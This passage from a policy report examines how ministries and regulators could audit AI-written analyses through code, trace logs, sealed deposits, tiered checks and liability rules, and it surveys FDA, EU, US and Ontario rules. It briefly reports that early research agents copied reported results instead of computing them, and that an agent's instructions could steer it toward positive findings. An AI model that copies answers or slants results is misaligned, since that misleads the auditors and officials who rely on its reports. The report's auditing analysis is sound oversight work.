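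An auditor can reduce this risk by hiding the reported result from the agent. The official could give the agent the ministry's code and data without the report, ask for the employment effect, and compare it with the 3.1 herself. Kohler and colleagues removed the results from their descriptions because agents in early versions of their system often copied them. A second agent can then compare the code with the report's text, but this step is harder to automate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which AI checkers with access to the logs caught nearly all the planted failures to run but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code.

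Giving agents separate jobs can help catch errors even if the agents share some weaknesses. Gao and Xiao report that cross-checks among their four specialized agents found the substantive errors before people reviewed the same material.

The ministry can measure how much two auditors overlap by giving both the same analyses with known errors. Suppose each finds 40 of 100 errors. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 36. If both miss 55, the second auditor finds only five that the first missed, and in the $50,000 example it would save $250 on average, less than its $390 cost. A person might be a better second auditor. In a survey of reviewers and chairs that Udell cites, 46.6% agreed that an AI reviewer had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty noticing, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

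## Existing rules on analysis code and logs, and the choices a wider rule would face

A company that sells AI-written reports may not supply a usable record unless somebody makes it. Some regulators, governments and courts already ask for parts of such a record, or have proposed to:

| Rule | What it asks for | Who can see it | Does anyone have to re-run the analysis? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
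| US guidance on drug trials | Data, and code for the main results | The regulator | No, but reviewers sometimes re-analyse the data | In use, nonbinding |
| BioCompute standard | A description of a bioinformatics workflow | The regulator | No | In use, optional |
| US order on "gold standard science" | Data, models and code behind influential government science | The public, with exceptions | No | Issued in May 2025 |
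| EU AI Act | Logs of how high-risk systems operate | The provider, and regulators on request | No | Starts in December 2027 for most uses |
| US evidence rule 707 | Proof that an AI output is reliable | The court and the other side | No, but the court would consider whether anyone could | Stalled |
| Ontario's evidence rules | The AI system, training data, inputs and prompts, if the judge asks | The court and the other side | No | Draft |

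None of these requires every seller of AI-written analyses to make them re-runnable.

### Drug trials and bioinformatics

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for code and records that auditors can re-run. In the December 2025 edition of its guide to submitting study data, the FDA (2025) recommends that companies send the source code that created their analysis datasets and the tables and figures for their main results on whether the drug works. It also recommends that they state the software version and operating system and explain how they filled in missing values.

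The FDA's data format might have revealed the ministry's early leavers. It gives every trial participant a row, with flags that show which analyses include them. An intention-to-treat analysis normally keeps everyone assigned to a treatment, while a per-protocol analysis keeps only those who followed the trial's rules. With similar flags in the ministry's data, the official would have seen 10,000 people in one group and 8,000 in the other, and could have asked which group the 3.1 points referred to.

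The FDA's request covers the code for reported results but not for analyses that a company tried and dropped. Reviewers also receive the trial's statistical analysis plan, so they can at least compare the reported analysis with the planned one.

FDA reviewers use the data companies submit. PharmaSUG (2026), a paper from a conference of pharmaceutical programmers, quotes an FDA review of a GlaxoSmithKline product in which an agency "clinical data scientist" ran an independent safety analysis on two of the submitted datasets. The code can be harder to use. Slides from PharmaSUG (2023) criticize programs that need several layers of macros (reusable blocks of code) to produce one table. When programs are this complex, reviewers may have to ask the company for a step-by-step explanation and simpler code, so a company can submit all its code without making the analysis easy to check. The FDA can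 fix this because its reviewers try to use the files and can ask for better ones.

For bioinformatics, such as the analysis of DNA sequences, the agency also supports a standard format called BioCompute, or IEEE 2791-2020. It announced this in 2020 in *Electronic Submissions; Data Standards*, and three FDA centres have adopted the format. A presentation on the FDA website describes BioCompute as a protocol for reporting and documentation that people can combine with workflow languages such as Nextflow. The workflow language provides the part a computer can run. If the ministry received only a BioCompute description of its analysis, the official could see the steps but would still need the scripts and data to get 3.1.

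### Research behind US government decisions

A May 2025 US executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), is closer to the ministry's situation. It requires agencies to publish the data, models and source code behind "influential scientific information", which is information the agency expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. A US agency that expanded a training scheme because of the 3.1 figure might well have to publish the code.

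The order has several large gaps:

- It covers only information in the agency's possession. If the AI company sends a report and keeps the scripts, the agency has no code to publish. Agencies must hold contractors to the order only "to the extent practicable".
- Agencies can withhold sensitive personal data and confidential business information. They also don't have to publish the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets.
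- A senior appointee in each agency runs the process for handling alleged violations, so the agency that produced an analysis also judges complaints about it. The order gives nobody a right to sue.

It also doesn't require anyone to run the published code. According to the Department of Commerce, the White House science office issued guidance on the order in June 2025. *OSTP Issues Guidance for Implementing “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order*, from the American Educational Research Association, describes the guidance as encouraging agencies to share data and code in public repositories, which is weaker than requiring them to.

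Agencies may also disagree about what the order requires them to achieve. Its first requirement is that science be "reproducible", but the Treasury Department's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* lists "replicable" instead, then explains that the requirement covers both ideas. Publishing code and data can be enough for reproducibility, but not for replicability.

### Logs of how a system operates

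The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date and notes that some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

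An operating log has a different purpose from executable provenance. Suppose the ministry also uses an AI system to decide which job-seekers to offer a place on the training scheme. Part of its log might read:

```
2028-03-04 10:15:22   case 48213   model v7   score 0.64   offer place
2028-03-04 10:15:29   case 48214   model v7   score 0.31   no offer
2028-03-04 10:15:31   case 48215   model v7   error        sent to staff
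```

With enough of these entries, a regulator could find out when the system failed, or whether it offered fewer places to older people after an update. But nobody could calculate the 3.1 points from them, because they don't record who had a job a year later, who was left out of the evaluation or how the comparison group was chosen.

Conversely, re-running the evaluation's code on its data would reproduce the 3.1 figure but wouldn't show how the selection system treated case 48214. A ministry that uses both systems needs both kinds of record. The law might not cover the evaluation, because a one-off estimate of a scheme's effect doesn't decide anything about a particular job-seeker.

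A trace log, like an operating log, lists events in order, but it follows one analysis from the first prompt to the reported number. To be useful to an auditor, it also has to identify the exact code and data behind each event. A law that required only "logs" might not require any of this.

### AI analyses as evidence in court

In US federal courts, an expert witness who relies on an AI system must show that it is reliable. The rules are less clear when the witness isn't an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

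The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considered a new Rule 707 to close this gap and received more than 70 written comments on it. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. The chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a revised draft for further study. This draft would normally require the side offering an AI output to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it.

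According to a note attached to the draft, courts would usually consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, "whether the output can be reproduced or audited", and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to the system.

These are factors for a judge to weigh rather than requirements. In exceptional cases, a party could present convincing validation tests instead of an expert. Relying on tests could be reasonable for a system that does the same task every time, such as matching faces, but tests are a poor substitute for a record when an agent designs each analysis afresh. Even if the ministry's system had estimated 95 of 100 earlier effects correctly, the official wouldn't know whether its estimate of 3.1 was correct.

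Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

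Ontario's draft rules cover records more directly. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system it used, along with the training data, inputs and prompts. If a party presents AI-generated material without disclosing its origin, the court would presume it inadmissible. In early November the draft was with the province's attorney general, and the revised text was due that month.

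### Which outputs to cover

A wider rule would first have to define which analyses it covers. The FDA can identify the main results easily because a trial names its main outcomes in advance. The EU's list of high-risk areas is also fairly predictable, but it can miss an important analysis in an unlisted area. The US order comes closer to what matters because it considers an analysis's effect on decisions, but the agency assesses that effect for its own work. The order's focus on "scientific information" might also exclude something like the Veterans Affairs tool, which produced a list of contracts to cancel.

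Another option is to set the requirements by how much money an error could waste. The break-even figures in the earlier cost calculation suggest rough thresholds of $10,000 for an AI audit and $140,000 for reading all the code. A ministry might therefore use three tiers:

| Possible loss from an error | What the producer supplies | What the ministry checks |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | A short declaration of how it used AI | Nothing, unless someone complains |
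| $10,000 to $140,000 | Code, data, environment, stored model responses and a list of all runs | It re-runs the analysis and commissions an AI audit |
| Over $140,000 | All of this, plus the full trace log and a plan deposited in advance | An expert also reads the code |

These thresholds would change if serious errors were more or less common than the 10% assumed in that calculation. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, so an analysis that affects who receives benefits or medical treatment could belong in the top tier whatever it costs.

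The ministry should add up the stakes across every use of the same code. Otherwise, a company could keep a large risk in the lowest tier by splitting it among many small reports.

For that tier, eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* describes the AI Declaration Format, a small text file that states which AI tools a producer used and what for. Its developers say adding one takes about five minutes. Software can flag contradictions, such as a declaration of no AI use in a file that lists three models. The file is self-reported and contains nothing to run, so no one can use it to verify a number. But the Australian government would at least have learned from it that Deloitte had used AI.

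Tiers also help small producers, who must spread fixed costs over fewer reports. If a recording system costs $20,000 a year, a company that writes 2,000 reports pays $10 for each, while one that writes 20 pays $1,000. Reiss and colleagues similarly point out that in research, a simple regression on public data needs much less infrastructure than a complex simulation on sensitive data. The ministry could reduce the cost further by providing the recorded environment. Small companies would then only have to work inside it, and the ministry would not have to trust logs from 50 different systems.

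### Conclusions that no script can produce

Some parts of a report don't come from a calculation. A script can produce the figure of 3.1, but not the conclusion that the scheme is "worth expanding", which depends on the cost, the alternatives and how much the ministry values an extra job.

The AI Accountability Lab, a small research group that evaluates AI, makes not using generative AI its default in its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026). The group sees a possible role for AI in writing code once a researcher has set the design, but strongly questions using it to generate hypotheses or synthesize findings. It also asks how much confidence people can have in findings that depend on models their providers have since withdrawn.

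A rule that covered only calculations would miss the judgements drawn from them, which may be the least reliable part of a report. Kosmos was wrong more often in its syntheses than in its statements about data. The producer can't turn a judgement into code that auditors can re-run, but it can label the judgement as such, list the results it rests on and state what would change it. For the training scheme, the producer might write, "We recommend expansion if the effect is at least 2 points." When the official restores the early leavers and gets an effect of 1.3 points, she knows that the recommendation no longer follows.

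### Code alone or the full trace log

A rule requiring only code would be simpler and raise fewer objections, but the official would not see the other 39 estimates or the prompts.

Prompts are the most contested part of the log. Wilbur reports Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the Ontario committee, as saying that asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues may give a very different answer from asking about the employee's *lack* of productivity. But a lawyer's prompts may reveal case strategy and are arguably covered by legal privilege. The draft rules therefore let a party decline to disclose its prompts, but the judge may then exclude the evidence.

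The same approach could work for trade secrets. A company may have spent months writing its system's standing instructions and not want competitors to read them. But those instructions could also tell the agent to look for positive results, as some did in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. The company could show them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses, the ministry can treat the 3.1 as unverified and decline to pay for it.

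Trace logs can also contain personal data. If the system sends a caseworker's notes to a model, the log records them in the prompt, and a notebook may display rows of the employment register beneath a cell. The ministry could publish the code and a short summary of the log, with the number of runs and the range of estimates, and give the full log only to the auditor. Readers would then learn that the 3.1 was the largest of forty estimates without seeing anyone's records.

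### Access to confidential data

Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish the employment register, but not a good reason to leave the analysis unchecked. Data-sharing agreements and ethics applications can include the verifier's access that Reiss and colleagues recommend, and secure facilities such as SANE in the Netherlands and CASD in France already exist for such work. For the training scheme, the process could be:

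1. The ministry's agreement with the company names an outside verifier and allows access to the register.
2. The company runs its analysis in the secure facility, which keeps the code, the log and a fixed copy of the data.
3. The verifier re-runs the analysis there and tries other versions, such as one with the early leavers.
4. Staff at the facility check that the results don't identify anyone.
5. The verifier publishes the findings, including any failure to reproduce the 3.1.

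The last step matters because the ministry may not want to hear that its scheme doesn't work. The check isn't an audit if the ministry chooses the verifier and can suppress the findings.

The company can also publish a synthetic version of the data, which contains invented people but preserves some of the statistical patterns of the real ones. Outsiders could use it to test whether the code runs and to see how editing the code changes the results. They couldn't confirm the 3.1 this way, because the synthetic data would give a somewhat different number. Reiss and colleagues also suggest sharing the log files from the run on the real data. Outsiders could then see the original output, though they would have to trust that nobody had edited it.

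### Deposit or production on demand

A rule could require companies to deposit a record with every report or to produce it only when someone asks. For AI-written analyses, producing records on request saves little money, even though most reports will never face a challenge. Nobody can recreate a trace log afterwards, so the company has to keep one for every report under either rule, and depositing it adds little more than the cost of storage.

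Waiting until someone asks also makes failure more likely. Reiss and colleagues warn that requests for materials "available upon request" often go unanswered, and the journal policies that relied on such requests performed poorly. An AI provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks, and a company that knows which report is under suspicion can clean up the record before handing it over.

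A compromise is for the company to deposit a sealed copy of the files with an independent archive on the day of the report, to be opened only for an audit. This protects the company's secrets outside an audit and gives the auditor the files as they were when the ministry made its decision. The ministry could require the deposit in its contracts without a new law. The deposit would also avoid the problem under the US order, where an agency has nothing to publish if its contractor kept the code.

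### Checking every record or a random sample

Even a good deposit rule can become a formality if nobody opens the files. To guard against this, the ministry could automatically re-run every package in a clean environment before it pays. This would cost little and would catch missing files and broken code.

Finding errors in code that runs costs more. Suppose the ministry receives 1,000 reports a year, 100 of them contain a serious error, and an AI audit costs $390 and catches 40% of such errors:

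| | Audit every report | Audit a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $390,000 | $39,000 |
| Serious errors caught, out of 100 | About 40 | About 4 |

Random audits therefore leave nearly all the errors in place. They are more useful for estimating how common errors are, although a sample of 100 reports gives only a rough estimate. If the audits find four errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 25%, even if the 40% catch rate is correct.

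Random audits can also deter companies from skipping records and checks. Suppose a company saves $500 per report by not keeping a proper record, and an audit always detects this. With a 10% chance of an audit, a penalty above $5,000 outweighs the saving. Analytical errors are harder to deter because an audit has only a 40% chance of catching one, which makes the overall chance 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. If a company saves $500 by skipping its own checks and so lets an error through, the penalty would need to be more than $12,500.

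The ministry should probably combine the two approaches by auditing every report in the top tier and a random sample of the rest. Someone other than the company should draw the sample after the company has deposited its records. Otherwise, the company could prepare good records only for the reports it expects the auditor to choose.

The auditor can also test whether a package is usable by trying to change the analysis. For instance, the contract might require that a competent analyst be able to add or remove a group of participants within an hour. Code with many layers of macros could pass an automatic re-run but fail this test.

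### Who is liable

An AI system can't pay damages, so a rule has to divide responsibility among the people and organizations involved. The company controls the system, the code and the log, while the ministry supplies the register and makes the decision. It would be reasonable to hold each responsible for its own part. The company would pay if its code wrongly removed 2,000 people, and the ministry would bear the loss if the register was wrong.

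Existing rules place the burden on different parties. Under the draft evidence rules, the party that presents an AI output has to defend it and can't use it as evidence if that defense fails. Under the US order, an agency is accountable mainly to itself. Deloitte gave back part of its fee, but a refund may be much smaller than the loss from a bad decision.

Heavy liability for errors could discourage companies from keeping good records, because a detailed log can be used as evidence against them. A company that deletes its log might escape blame for an error that a more careful competitor has to pay for. To avoid this, the penalty for a missing or false record should exceed the penalty for an honest error that the record reveals. Ontario's draft rules are somewhat similar because a party that discloses its use of AI can still argue that the evidence is reliable, while one that hides it starts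 with a presumption against it.

Liability is harder to set for auditors, because few would accept the work if they had to pay for every error they missed. Even the best teams in the 2024 trial missed most of the known errors. A contract could instead make auditors liable for skipping required steps, such as comparing the number of people in the raw data with the number in the final analysis.

The ministry should also name the official who accepts the report. Otherwise, as at Veterans Affairs, an outsider might be able to examine the code but not hold anyone responsible for acting on its results.
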